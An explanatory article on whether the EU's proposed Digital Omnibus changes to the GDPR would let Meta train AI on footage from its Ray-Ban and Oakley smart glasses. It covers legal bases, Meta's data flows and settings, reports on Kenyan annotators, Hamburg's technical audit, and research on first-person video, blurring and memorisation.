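# Could the EU's Privacy Reform Let Meta Train AI on Smart Glasses Footage?

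## What was reported, and what does a reader need to know to follow it?

On 2 December 2026 the online magazine Tech Policy Press published Joana Soares's *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, which analyses how proposed changes to EU privacy law could affect people recorded by smart glasses. Smart glasses look like ordinary spectacles but contain a camera, microphones and speakers, and often an AI assistant that answers questions about what the wearer sees. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, sells them under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands. The European Commission proposed the changes in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. They would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which applies in every member state, but they are not yet law.

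### What Soares claims

Soares correctly reports that the member states back "legitimate interest" as an explicit legal basis for training AI. A legal basis is the ground on which an organisation may use personal data, and this one does not require the consent of the people concerned. The Council of the EU, which brings together the governments of the 27 member states, announced their common position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the core of the new article allows a company to process personal data on this basis when it develops or operates an AI system or model.

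AI companies often rely on legitimate interest already, as Cornelißen points out. Lawyers dispute whether they may, and the new article would explicitly permit it. A commentary from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, likewise describes the Commission's proposal as writing existing practice into law. It adds that the EU's data protection authorities agreed with the premise in a joint opinion of February 2026 but thought the addition unnecessary. How much the article would change depends on how legally secure that practice is today.

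Soares also reports that the Council dropped an unconditional right to object. The Commission had proposed that right, as Soares explains further down, and nobody has it today for AI training. The Council went back to the right to object in Article 21 of the existing GDPR, which a company can override in some circumstances. People who want their image left out of a training set would therefore have less protection than under the Commission's draft, but roughly the same as they have now.

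The article's headline comes from its claim that recordings from smart glasses could be among the data affected. Soares is right to write "could", because the proposed provision concerns AI in general rather than cameras, glasses or Meta specifically, and readers have to infer its effect on the glasses.

The inference is natural, and others had made it before. When allegations about Meta's handling of glasses footage surfaced in March 2026, members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether the Digital Omnibus might dilute privacy protection, as reported in Digital Watch's *EU pressures Meta over alleged smart glasses privacy breaches*. The privacy campaign group noyb, which opposes the reform, reads the Council's text as covering any personal data an AI company can get hold of, including data about people who were never its customers, a group that includes most passers-by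 on a street. noyb's *AI* (2026) also argues that using data in the context of AI would become lawful automatically. Cornelißen disagrees, arguing that a company would still have to weigh its interest against those of the people concerned. The two accounts are compatible on the breadth of the article.

The reform's breadth alone would not produce the effect in Soares's headline. Footage also has to leave the glasses and reach Meta, and Meta has to use it for training as well as for answering the wearer's questions. Current law also has to restrict that training to some degree, or the reform would not be what allows it. These are questions of fact or law that the Council's text does not settle.

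### The GDPR on a busy street

An example makes the legal terms that recur in this dispute easier to understand. Suppose someone wearing the glasses walks through a town centre and records a woman talking on her phone at a tram stop, a man leaving a kidney clinic, and a few dozen people marching behind a political party's banner.

*Personal data* means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The woman's face and voice are personal data even if the wearer doesn't know who she is, because somebody could work it out. Footage of an empty tram is not personal data. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition so that information would no longer count as personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person it relates to. The Council refused, and its position of October 2026 keeps the current definition (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating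 stance on Digital Omnibus*).

The *controller* is whoever decides why and how to process the data, and must meet the GDPR's duties. With smart glasses this can be the wearer, the manufacturer, the provider of a linked app or AI service, or several of them jointly. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, considered these possibilities in its non-binding *Statement on Smart glasses* of 13 October 2026. If the wearer sends the street clip only to a sister, the GDPR does not apply to the wearer, because the law exempts purely personal and household activity. If the wearer posts the same clip on a public account, the exemption no longer applies and the wearer becomes a controller. If the wearer asks the assistant about a building, and the company analyses an image in which the woman at the tram stop also appears, the company is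 a controller for that analysis. The statement makes clear that the wearer's exemption does not extend to the company. The company also may not rely on wearers to meet its own duties, such as informing the people in the picture.

A controller needs at least one *legal basis* for whatever it does with personal data. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six.

| Legal basis | An example from the same street |
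|---|---|
| Consent | A passer-by agrees to appear in a filmed interview |
| Contract | A tour guide films a customer who has ordered a video of the walk |
| Legal obligation | The tram operator keeps a recording of an accident because a statute requires it |
| Vital interests | A paramedic watches a clip of a man's collapse in order to treat him |
| Public task | The city films a junction under powers that a statute gives it |
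| Legitimate interest | A jeweller films the shop doorway after two break-ins |

Most of these legal bases don't apply to a company that wants to train AI on footage of strangers. It has no contract with them, no law requires it to train a model, nobody's life depends on the result, and it is not carrying out a public task. That leaves consent and legitimate interest, so the argument over the reform is almost entirely about those two.

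*Consent* is permission that a person gives in advance, freely, for a specific purpose and knowing what it covers, and that the person can later withdraw. Silence does not count. To train on the street clip with consent, the company would have to ask the woman, the man outside the clinic and every marcher whose face is recognisable. The law firm Noerr, which welcomed the Commission's proposal, calls the present reliance on consent for AI training barely workable. Noerr was discussing AI training in general, but consent is surely harder to get for footage of a crowd than for the posts of registered users, whom a company can at least reach with a pop-up.

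*Legitimate interest* does not require anyone's consent. The company must have a real and lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it. This last condition is called the balancing test, and the GDPR gives particular weight to children in it. The jeweller would probably pass because the break-ins are real, the camera covers one doorway, and customers can see it. A company that trains a model on faces from a tram stop has a harder case, although not necessarily a hopeless one. The GDPR's other duties still apply. *The Digital Omnibus*, a summary of the Commission's proposal by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, mentions transparency and data minimisation, which means using no more data than necessary.

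In practice, consent and legitimate interest differ most in who has to act. If the woman at the tram stop does nothing, a company relying on consent may not use her image, but one relying on legitimate interest may, provided the balancing test comes out in its favour. The company first carries out that test itself, and an authority or a court reviews the result only later, if at all. The woman can object, but only if she knows the footage exists.

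*Special categories* are data that Article 9 of the GDPR protects more strictly. They include data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual life, as well as biometric data used to identify someone. On the imagined street, a shot of the man leaving the kidney clinic arguably reveals something about his health, and footage of the march reveals the marchers' political opinions. A picture of the woman's face is ordinary personal data, but it becomes special category data once software measures her face to identify her.

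Article 9 forbids processing sensitive data unless one of its own exceptions applies, and legitimate interest is not one of them. A company could therefore have a legal basis for training on most of the clip but not on the few seconds outside the clinic. The Commission proposed a new exception for sensitive data that ends up in a training set even though the developer doesn't need it, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the Council kept the idea and says it has added safeguards. Street footage contains a lot of sensitive data, so this exception may matter as much for glasses as the article on legitimate interest.

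### One package, two laws

The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal for EU legislation of this kind. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council each adopt a position on it, usually with many amendments. Negotiators from all three institutions then work out a single final text in closed-door talks called a trilogue (ztfr.eu, *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, 2026). Parliament and Council must both formally adopt that text before it appears in the EU's Official Journal and takes effect.

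"Omnibus" is Brussels shorthand for one legal instrument that changes many others. This package consists of two proposals (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*), which the Commission published on 19 November 2025. One amends the AI Act, the EU's law on the risks of AI systems. The other amends the GDPR, along with the rules on cookies, data sharing and the reporting of security incidents. The two are easy to confuse, but they have moved at very different speeds.

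The AI Act part is now law. According to a timeline on the legal news site Mondaq, the Council was ready for trilogue on 13 March 2026 and Parliament on 18 March. The negotiators had a deal by the end of May. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, as noted in Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, and the law entered into force on 27 July, a little over eight months after the proposal. Legislators hurried because the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems would otherwise have applied from 2 August, and the amendment was mainly meant to postpone them.

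That law does not decide whether Meta may train on footage of strangers. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes nine changes, including later deadlines, relief for smaller firms and a ban on AI that produces sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban may well matter to someone whom a stranger has photographed with smart glasses, but none of the nine changes gives a company a legal basis for training on personal data. Even specialists can mix up the two laws. Loyens & Loeff list the new basis for AI training among adjustments to the AI Act, although it would be an article of the GDPR.

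The article Soares writes about belongs to the data part, which has not reached trilogue. It exists in two versions, Article 88c in the Commission's proposal of November 2025 and Article 88bis in the Council's position of October 2026. Parliament has not yet adopted a position and is expected to do so in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Any description of what the reform would do is therefore incomplete unless it is clear which version is meant.

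Proposals can also change substantially before they become law. In the AI Act part, the Commission wanted to tie the new deadlines to the availability of technical standards. Rijo reports that Parliament insisted on fixed dates, and the law now contains them. An earlier Council draft deleted the article on AI training and moved its substance into a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles of an EU law. Noerr criticised that draft. By October the Council had put the provision back among the articles. Parliament could accept it, rewrite it or delete it. Until the institutions agree on a final text and that text takes effect, the current GDPR governs whatever Meta does with the footage.

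## What do Meta's glasses record, and where does the footage go?

How Meta uses footage depends first on why the glasses recorded it. When a wearer records a video to keep, the file goes to the glasses' memory and then to the wearer's phone. Meta says it does not train AI on these videos. When a wearer asks the assistant about something in view, the glasses take a picture and send it to Meta, which says it uses people's interactions with the assistant to improve its AI. A stored video can still reach Meta if the wearer later sends it to the assistant or posts it publicly.

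### The glasses on sale

Meta develops the glasses with EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear group that owns Ray-Ban and Oakley. The first generation of the Ray-Ban Meta came out in 2023. The second was on sale in Germany by August 2026, when *Big Brother is watching* (2026), by the human rights organisation HateAid, called for a ban on its sale there. The range also includes an Oakley line and a more elaborate model, the Meta Ray-Ban Display. According to Meta's *How to capture photos and videos with AI glasses*, wearers of the Display see what they are recording on a small screen and can zoom by rolling a wrist, which a wristband detects.

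PPC Land (2026), a news site for the marketing industry, reports that the first generation has a 12-megapixel wide-angle camera, five microphones, two speakers, a touch panel, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 32 gigabytes of storage. According to Ray-Ban's German-language FAQ, customers also need a smartphone with Meta's companion app (formerly Meta View, now Meta AI), an internet connection and a valid Meta account.

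The AI functions use the same camera and microphones. A wearer can, for example, ask the assistant to translate a menu or name the building across the street (Nicolaus, 2026, *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen*). In a "live AI" session, the assistant listens continuously so the wearer can keep talking to it about what is in view. Meta brought the assistant to France, Italy, Ireland and Spain in November 2024, as PPC Land reported at the time.

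Sales have grown quickly, although the public figures are rough. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), worldwide deliveries of smart glasses grew 110% in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier. *Ray-Ban Meta AI Glasses a Hit but Face Privacy Concerns* (Reuters, 2025) reported in December 2025 that the glasses had meaningfully increased EssilorLuxottica's revenue for the first time. Meta (2026) says millions of people use its AI glasses every day, a count that includes those who are only listening to music. These figures are all global, so they don't show how many Europeans wear the glasses or how many use the camera.

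### A video the wearer keeps

Suppose the wearer at the tram stop records a short video of the town centre as a souvenir, with the woman on her phone in the background. The wearer can start recording by pressing a button or saying "Hey Meta, take a video". A white light on the frame shows that the glasses are recording, and the glasses store the video in their own memory.

Footage next goes from the glasses to the wearer's phone. Meta says that wearers choose when to import their photos and videos, and there is a setting for this. But Meta's *How to share photos and videos with AI glasses* explains that automatic import may be on by default, depending on the phone and the software version. Either way, importing moves the footage to the phone's photo gallery and does not by itself give Meta a copy.

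Some features may have to send footage through Meta's servers, such as when the wearer asks the glasses to send a photo to a friend. Meta's *Learn more about cloud media on AI glasses* says the company keeps such files for 30 days and then deletes them automatically. The wearer can switch this "cloud media" function on or off in the app, and deleting a video from the app's gallery also deletes the cloud copy. Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* mentions automatic capture as another feature that relies on cloud media. It also reports that Meta says it doesn't use the content of these photos and videos for advertising or for training its AI, whether cloud media is on or off.

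A video of the woman at the tram stop can therefore reach Meta's servers without being used for training, if Meta keeps its word. But Meta's assurance also depends on what the wearer does with the video. Sunglass Hut's *Privacy on Meta AI glasses*, a FAQ for staff who sell the glasses, repeats that Meta does not train on photos and videos in the wearer's gallery, but adds that once the wearer shares them with another product, such as Meta AI or a cloud service, that product's policies apply. If the wearer opens the video in Meta AI and asks for a better caption, the promise about gallery footage no longer rules out training on it.

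Posting has a similar effect. Meta began training its AI on public posts by adult users in the EU on 27 May 2025, according to PPC Land. A wearer who posts the video to a public Instagram account adds it to the material Meta openly says it uses. The same is true of a video from a phone, but the glasses make it easier to film strangers in passing, and the woman in the background has no say in whether the account is public.

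### A picture for the assistant

Now suppose that instead of recording, the wearer looks at the old post office behind the tram stop and asks the assistant when it was built. The glasses take a photo for the assistant to analyse and send it through the phone to Meta. Meta's system works out an answer, which the wearer hears through the speakers. The woman on her phone may be in this photo too, although the question had nothing to do with her.

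A hospital employee asked the data protection authority of the German state of Thuringia (TLfDI) whether staff could wear the glasses at work. In *Smart Classes im Krankenhaus*, the authority explained that the glasses can save recordings locally on the phone, but can also send them through the phone directly to Meta for processing by AI.

The wearer is less likely to notice what happens to the assistant's pictures than to a souvenir video. Engadget points out that Meta stores these pictures, but they do not appear in the phone's camera roll. The wearer in our example would find no photo of the post office there, and might not realise that Meta has one with a stranger in it.

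It is less clear how long Meta keeps pictures taken for the assistant. The 30-day limit applies to cloud media. Meta's disclosure for the Meta AI app has another category, "Related Service Data". Meta says it keeps this data for as long as it needs to in order to provide its products, comply with the law or protect its own or others' interests, and it decides the period case by case. It also lists improving its products among the purposes. If pictures for the assistant fall into this category, they have no fixed expiry date.

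A live AI session can capture much more than a single photo. According to the FAQ for sales staff, the glasses listen continuously only if the wearer starts such a session, and the wearer can review or delete the session history afterwards. Those controls don't help a passer-by who has no account and doesn't know about the session.

The Decoder, an online magazine about AI, notes that the assistant automatically processes speech, text, images and sometimes video, and that users cannot turn this off. To some extent that is unavoidable, since an assistant can't identify a building without analysing a picture of it. A wearer who objects can choose not to use the assistant. Training is different, because Meta could identify the building and then delete the picture. Keeping the picture to build a better model is a separate decision, which Meta has made largely in its own favour.

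### What Meta says about training

Meta has said for some time that material sent to the assistant can be used for training. It confirmed to the news site TechCrunch that it would train on pictures the glasses' AI had analysed, as PC Gamer's *Meta will use pictures and voice recorded* reported. Recordings of voice commands would also be used, unless the wearer opted out. PetaPixel's *Meta Updates Smart Glasses Policy to Expand AI Data Collection* (2025) reported a spokesperson as saying that photos and videos stay on the phone and are not automatically used for training unless the wearer shares them with Meta AI or another service.

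The clearest statement on the EU is in the FAQ for sales staff, which says that Meta uses EU users' interactions with Meta AI, "voice or otherwise", to train multimodal AI, meaning AI that handles images and sound as well as text. The FAQ gives the starting date as 27 May 2026, while PPC Land gives 27 May 2025, when Meta also began using public posts. The later year may be a typing error, since the day and month match, or Meta may have started with the glasses a year after its other products. Both dates have passed, so under either one Meta now trains on these interactions.

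The FAQ is less clear about what counts as an interaction. Its examples include messages to AI chats, questions, and images that Meta AI generates on request, but not photos that the glasses take to answer a question. Wearers in the EU therefore have to infer whether Meta trains on those photos. It probably does, because it collects interactions to improve an AI that understands images, and the statement to TechCrunch included images.

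The formal rules are spread over several documents. The FAQ refers customers to a supplemental privacy policy for Meta's headsets and glasses and to separate terms for its AI services. The current version of the supplemental policy took effect on 21 October 2025 and builds on the company's general privacy policy (Meta, 2025). The settings are just as scattered, and some have names that imply they do more than they actually do.

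| Setting or choice | What the wearer decides | What it does not affect |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic import | Whether videos move from the glasses to the phone without further action | Whether the wearer later shares them with Meta |
| Cloud media | Whether certain features may send gallery photos and videos to Meta's servers | Pictures that the glasses take for the assistant |
| Additional Data | Whether Meta receives extra information about how the wearer uses the device | Photos and videos |
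| Storage of voice recordings | Whether Meta keeps future recordings of what the wearer says to the assistant | Recordings that Meta already holds |
| Objection to AI training | Whether Meta trains on the wearer's interactions with the assistant | The processing that the assistant needs to give an answer |

"Additional Data" is probably the easiest of these to misunderstand. Meta asks owners whether they want to share it and says it uses it mainly to develop and improve products. But Meta says this choice does not cover photos and videos captured by the glasses, so declining does not keep them out of AI training. To do that, the owner has to object to AI training itself or not use the assistant's camera functions at all.

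Meta's practices in the EU and the US seem to differ more in timing and choice than in principle. The FAQ says that Meta did not train the model behind the glasses on information from EU users of its apps before the May starting date. The statement to TechCrunch mentioned no such delay for American users. According to PC Gamer, Meta uses voice recordings unless the wearer opts out, whereas the privacy policy that The Decoder examined requires active consent to store them for product improvement. The Hamburg authority also found that wearers give consent and can withdraw it. For pictures, EU wearers are notified about training and can object, while PC Gamer mentions an opt-out only for voice.

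The British and American versions of Meta's help page *Learn more about cloud media on AI glasses* give the same instructions for switching cloud media on and off. This is only weak evidence about what an owner in France would read, because Britain is no longer in the EU.

The wearer makes all of these choices. If the wearer doesn't object, Meta's terms allow it to train on the interaction, including whatever the glasses captured of other people. The Hamburg authority thinks the GDPR generally does not allow this.

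### The people who label the footage

People often have to describe images before a model can learn what they show. Meta outsourced this work to Sama, a company with offices in Nairobi, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses*. The same article reports that two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, published an investigation into the work on 27 February 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026) notes that the newspapers worked with Naipanoi Lepapa, a freelance journalist based in Kenya.

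The investigation rests largely on what Sama's data annotators told the reporters. Annotators label images, video and speech so that an AI system can learn from them. Their tasks included drawing bounding boxes, according to Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments*. A bounding box is a rectangle around an object, such as a cup or a bicycle, that shows the system where the object is in the image. The annotators also described objects and sorted them into categories.

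Much of what the workers saw was private. WeeTracker's *Meta’s Smart Glasses Send Intimate User Footage To Kenyan Contractors, Investigation Finds* (2026) lists people undressing, using the bathroom, having sex and entering credit card details. Fortune (2026) quotes one worker who doubted that the people in the videos knew about the recording, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording".

Another annotator, a contractor on a different continent from the couple, described watching a video in which a man puts his glasses on a bedside table and leaves the room, and his wife then comes in and changes her clothes. *The cost of the smarts behind smart glasses* (2026), a post on the blog A Learning Day, retells the scene. It is more informative than the general lists because it involves a bystander. The woman was not wearing the glasses, had not asked the assistant anything and had probably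 not agreed to any terms.

The scene is also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Meta's account, in which the assistant takes a photo when the wearer asks a question. A video that continues after the wearer has left the room must have started another way. The annotator could not say how it got on the screen. The man may have left a live AI session running, or recorded an ordinary video and later shared it with Meta AI. If he did neither, the footage reached annotators by a route that Meta's explanations for customers do not cover.

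Reports of the investigation also differ on how much choice the wearers had. Fortune reports that the footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training. WeeTracker reports the newspapers' claim that users could not disable the AI feature behind the data collection. These accounts could both be partly right if anyone who uses the assistant must accept the processing, but a separate setting controls whether the data is used for training. If that setting was on by default, though, "opted" overstates how much choice users made.

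Meta had promised some protection against this kind of exposure. In the FAQ for sales staff, Meta says that contractors sometimes review what users share with Meta AI, and that filters protect people's privacy and help to prevent identifying information from reaching reviewers. This is looser than a promise to blur every face. If the annotators' accounts are accurate, the filters failed at least in part, since they let through credit card numbers, which are identifying information. The accounts do not show how often recognisable faces got through. Even a reliable blur would have given the woman in the bedroom limited protection, since the annotator would still have seen her body and home, and her husband's user account might well point to her identity.

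Meta first responded by saying that humans may review interactions with its AI, but it did not directly address the intimate footage, according to Kanchwala (2026). Less than two months after publication, Meta ended its contract with Sama. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* reports that Meta said Sama "don't meet our standards", and that Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees on 16 April. Meta still uses contractors for review, according to the FAQ.

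The investigation is the most direct evidence so far on whether footage of strangers reaches Meta's AI training. Meta's terms allow for such use, and the annotators say they did the work. Their testimony doesn't establish whether any of the footage came from wearers in the EU. That depends partly on when Meta began training on EU interactions, which is uncertain. If it began in May 2025, European footage could have been in the annotators' queue by the time they spoke to the reporters. If it began in May 2026, there should have been none, at least not for training.

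### What the Hamburg authority found inside

Hamburg's data protection authority, which is responsible for Meta's services in Germany, started with the glasses rather than with where the footage ends up, as the Swedish newspapers did. On 10 September 2026 it published a 53-page report that combines a technical examination with a legal assessment. PPC Land describes both in detail.

The authority mainly tested the first-generation Ray-Ban Meta Wayfarer. Reuter (2026) mentions only this model in *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken*, while Nicolaus writes that the authority examined both generations. They could both be right if the authority used the second generation mainly for comparison, especially of the recording light, which it found hard to notice. The study's strongest evidence is therefore about a device that was three years old when the report appeared, although the companion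 app and Meta's servers have changed more since then than the frame has.

The investigators set the glasses up in a laboratory with a Google Pixel 7 phone running Android 13. They unpacked the Meta AI app, searched the data it stored on the phone and intercepted its internet traffic. They took the frame apart to reach the memory chip. They did part of the testing in autumn 2025. In March and April 2026 the authority requested copies of its data through Meta's account settings, as any user could, to see what the company had logged.

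The investigators could not bypass the encryption on most of the traffic between the app and Meta's servers. They could read one connection, which the app used for diagnostics. Each time the app synchronised, it sent the phone's model, operating system version and a persistent device identifier. These data allow Meta to recognise the same phone each time, but they contain no pictures of anybody.

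The authority also could not directly examine what the glasses keep in their own storage, because the memory chip had no accessible contact points and standard adapters could not read it. These two obstacles mean that the study neither confirms nor refutes Meta's central assurance about gallery footage. The investigators could not have distinguished a video that stayed on the glasses and phone from one that also went to Meta through an encrypted connection. The authority did not find that Meta secretly copies the gallery. Settling the question would require Meta's cooperation or powers to inspect its servers.

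The data on the phone itself was easier to read. The app logged each voice command with the time, the assistant's status as it moved from listening to processing, and the text of the answer it read out. If the wearer asks about a bystander, the assistant's description of that person can therefore remain in the log even if no picture remains on the phone.

The voice assistant rarely activated by accident in the test. The phrase "Hey Meta" worked almost only when the wearer said it, which the authority attributes to the arrangement of the five microphones. The few false activations came from similar-sounding words such as "metamorphosis", and the system usually detected the mistake and stopped. The assistant is therefore unlikely to record hours of audio unintentionally. The test doesn't explain the bedside video, because it covered the wake phrase and not recordings that somebody forgets to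 end.

Deleting data was more awkward. In autumn 2025 wearers could not delete all their chats with the assistant at once, and Meta added a button for this only in spring 2026. Even then, the same queries remained in a separate voice activity log in another menu. The app's "Data & Privacy" section let wearers export their data, but the controls for voice recordings were several menus deep in the device settings. A wearer who wanted to remove a conversation about the woman at the tram stop could easily delete one copy and miss the other.

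The finding that attracted the most attention was that the app's database on the phone contained tables with names such as "face", "face_group" and "face_low_confidence_pair". These names suggest that the tables are meant to sort faces and record which ones might belong to the same person. The tables were empty, and the authority concluded that the groundwork for facial recognition existed but found no proof that it was running.

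Before it stored some images on the phone, the app checked whether they contained faces and covered any it detected with a circle, as a privacy measure. Recognising a face would go further than detecting one, because it would mean comparing the face with others to find out whose it is, and that would trigger the stricter rules for biometric data. The circles were on copies stored on the phone, so they are not evidence of what an annotator in Nairobi would have seen.

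Journalists found more than the authority did. In June 2026 WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* described a dormant feature called NameTag inside the companion app, which people had downloaded more than 50 million times. Once active, it would turn faces captured by the glasses into biometric signatures and compare them with signatures stored on the wearer's phone. It would notify the wearer of a match and save cropped images of unrecognised faces in a folder marked "pending". According to WIRED's follow-up report, much of the code had been in the app since January, and Meta later deleted the system.

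PPC Land adds that WIRED and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that the software could be triggered manually to identify people the glasses had encountered before. It attributes the difference from Hamburg's result to the app versions tested, which is plausible because Meta changed the software in late June. The FAQ for sales staff says that Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses do not have facial recognition technology. That may be literally correct if the code was in the phone app and inactive, but a customer would be unlikely to understand it that way.

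None of this shows that Meta trained AI on faceprints. WIRED described a comparison on the wearer's phone, and the tables on Hamburg's test phone held no faces. The test could not show whether Meta analysed faces on its own servers, because the data the app sent there was encrypted.

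## Why is this footage useful for AI, and can a person be removed from a trained model?

Meta already has plenty of photos and videos to train on from adult users' public posts. Footage from glasses shows everyday activity from the viewpoint of the person doing it, which those posts rarely do. Researchers call this first-person or egocentric video. Models trained on it do measurably better at some tasks, especially controlling robot hands. But once a company has trained a model on such footage, it has no cheap and dependable way to remove one person from the model.

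### What first-person video adds

Someone who films a recipe for Instagram picks an angle, records the interesting steps and cuts the rest. Glasses on the same cook would also record the search for a lid and both hands struggling with a jar. This difference motivated *Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury et al., 2021), a video collection that Meta, then called Facebook, built with 13 universities. Web collections mostly show brief moments from a spectator's position, and models trained on them transfer poorly to the long, uncut first-person video that a robot or an assistant in a pair of glasses has to interpret. A typical Ego4D clip lasts eight minutes, while research on third-person video often uses ten-second clips.

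Sound and gaze help explain what the picture shows. *Project Aria* (2023) describes research glasses that Meta built to record both. A picture of someone holding a guitar may not show whether the person is playing it, but the sound does. Eye tracking can show whether the wearer is reading a book or checking the time. Based on its published components, the first-generation Ray-Ban Meta has no eye-tracking cameras, so its footage would include sound but not gaze.

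Speech is most useful when it refers to what the speaker can see. In *Ego-EXTRA*, a project with researchers from Meta, Ragusa, Mazzamuto and colleagues (2025) had experts act as the assistant in the glasses. Each expert watched through a trainee's camera and gave advice as the trainee worked, and the researchers synchronized the conversation with the video, gaze and hand positions. Meta's customers produce a rougher version of this material whenever they ask the assistant about something in view, because the question comes with a picture and an answer.

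Developers already use such pairs of video and text to build assistants, as *Pro²Assist* (2026) describes. *Egocentric Co-Pilot* (2026) reports that people using its experimental smart-glasses assistant completed more tasks than people using leading commercial ones. That result reflects the whole system, including how it handles speech and gaze, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of first-person training data.

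The evidence for robots is more direct. Developers usually train robots on recordings of machines that a person steers remotely, but these recordings are slow and expensive to make. In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared them with first-person video of people. They trained one copy of a model on 5,000 hours of robot recordings and another on 5,000 hours of human video, then gave both the same further training on 15 robot tasks. Video contains no motor commands, so software estimated the positions of the person's hands and converted them into robot movements.

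On 25 tasks new to both copies, the one trained on human video predicted the robot's actions with about 20% less error. On the 15 familiar tasks, the two performed similarly. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the variety in the human video, and to people working faster than remotely controlled robots. A hundred hours of human video contained about 45,000 movement sequences, against 8,000 for the robots. In trials on a real robot, the model trained on human video succeeded 90% of the time with unfamiliar objects. The comparison model in those trials failed every time, but it had neither kind of pretraining, so the trials don't show an advantage over robot data.

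Models also keep improving as they train on more footage. In *EgoScale*, a project led by the chipmaker NVIDIA, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video. Each doubling of the footage reduced the error in predicting hand movements by about the same amount, and robots performed better as the error fell. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) mentions another developer that has used up to a million hours. *EgoStudy* (2026) cautions that most evaluations report only a total error, which doesn't show which parts of skilled hand control improve.

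These results give Meta a reason to want first-person video, but they don't show that it needs footage from its customers, let alone footage of strangers. The robot models learn from the wearer's hands, so the face of a woman at a tram stop adds nothing. An assistant that answers questions in the street, however, has to handle pictures with people in them. Even so, there are sources other than customers. Ma and colleagues list a collection of more than 100,000 hours that 14,228 workers recorded with head-mounted glasses, mostly in factories.

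### How Meta's researchers collected their own footage

Meta has collected first-person video from recruited participants for years. The Ego4D dataset contains 3,670 hours of video from 931 people in nine countries, who wore cameras for one to ten hours at a time. They gave informed consent, could withdraw at any time and could review and redact their own videos. Each research team set its own detailed rules. Teams generally needed consent from everyone in a video recorded in a controlled environment. In public places, they generally had to blur faces and other identifying details. Participants agreed to leave their faces unblurred in 612 hours of the footage.

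The researchers relied on consent indoors and on blurring in the street, so they did not ask every passer-by for consent. Ego4D also needed a great deal of human labour, as Meta's commercial products do. Annotators spent more than 250,000 hours on it, and crowd workers at two sites in Africa did the labelling. Unlike with the footage in Nairobi, the wearers had joined a research project and knew that the video was for it.

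Project Aria followed with purpose-built glasses. A light shows when they are recording, and if a bystander objects, the wearer can use a switch that immediately stops and deletes the current recording. Researchers used the glasses for *Ego-Exo4D* (2023), which combines the view of a person doing a skilled activity with views from cameras around them. Some of the collections are small. Aria Everyday Activities, for example, has 143 recordings totaling 7.3 hours, according to *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026). The second-generation glasses sense more, including heart rate, according to a talk abstract from ICVSS, a summer school on computer vision.

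Recent projects have made consent more specific. Participants in *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), who wore Aria glasses, signed a form before recording and agreed to let the researchers publish the footage with blurred faces. The researchers asked anyone who objected to publication not to take part. Contributors to *Ego-OSCAR* (2026) recorded their own routines in places whose owners had given permission, and avoided public spaces. Household members and visitors still appeared, so the researchers blurred faces and screens before release.

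This approach costs more per hour than collecting footage that customers already send, and recruited participants may behave less naturally or visit fewer places. But it can be done with the same glasses. For *EgoVeil* (2026), ten participants recorded about six hours of daily life with Ray-Ban Meta glasses, then reviewed their recordings and marked what they wanted to hide.

### How reliable is blurring?

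Blurring software finds faces with a detector, which marks regions of the image that might be faces and gives each one a score. The software then blurs the regions whose score exceeds a threshold. A high threshold leaves some faces unblurred, while a low one also blurs things that are not faces.

Meta's tool, EgoBlur, has a default detection threshold of 0.9. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (2026) compared it with other tools on footage from cars and found that it missed many objects at that setting, so the researchers also ran it at 0.5. Their own method ignores faces below eight pixels. When they removed this limit, it caught a few more faces but produced about five times as many false detections. Cameras on cars and glasses film from different positions, so the error rates may differ, but small and partly hidden faces are common in footage from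 both.

A face-blurring tool that misses one face in a hundred may be good enough for a picture of one person, but it will probably leave somebody recognisable in a long video of a crowd. The same face appears in many frames, and missing it in one may be enough to identify the person. Annotators in Nairobi reported blurring failures, but even successful blurring does not disguise a person's voice. Blurring reduces how much personal data enters a training set, but does not reliably make the footage anonymous.

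### What training leaves in the model

During training, software gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and slightly adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine the model's output. After millions of these steps, the model normally contains no copy of the clip from the tram stop. The clip has helped adjust the same weights as all the other examples. The original file stays in the training set, which the company can keep and reuse.

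Sometimes a model retains much more. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) uses *memorisation* to mean that an image generator produces near-identical copies of a training image when given the matching text. *Extraction* is the deliberate attempt to get such copies out. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an attack that recovered 1,280 training images from models trained on a standard collection of small pictures. The attackers could search the training set and compare several models, which an outsider normally could not do.

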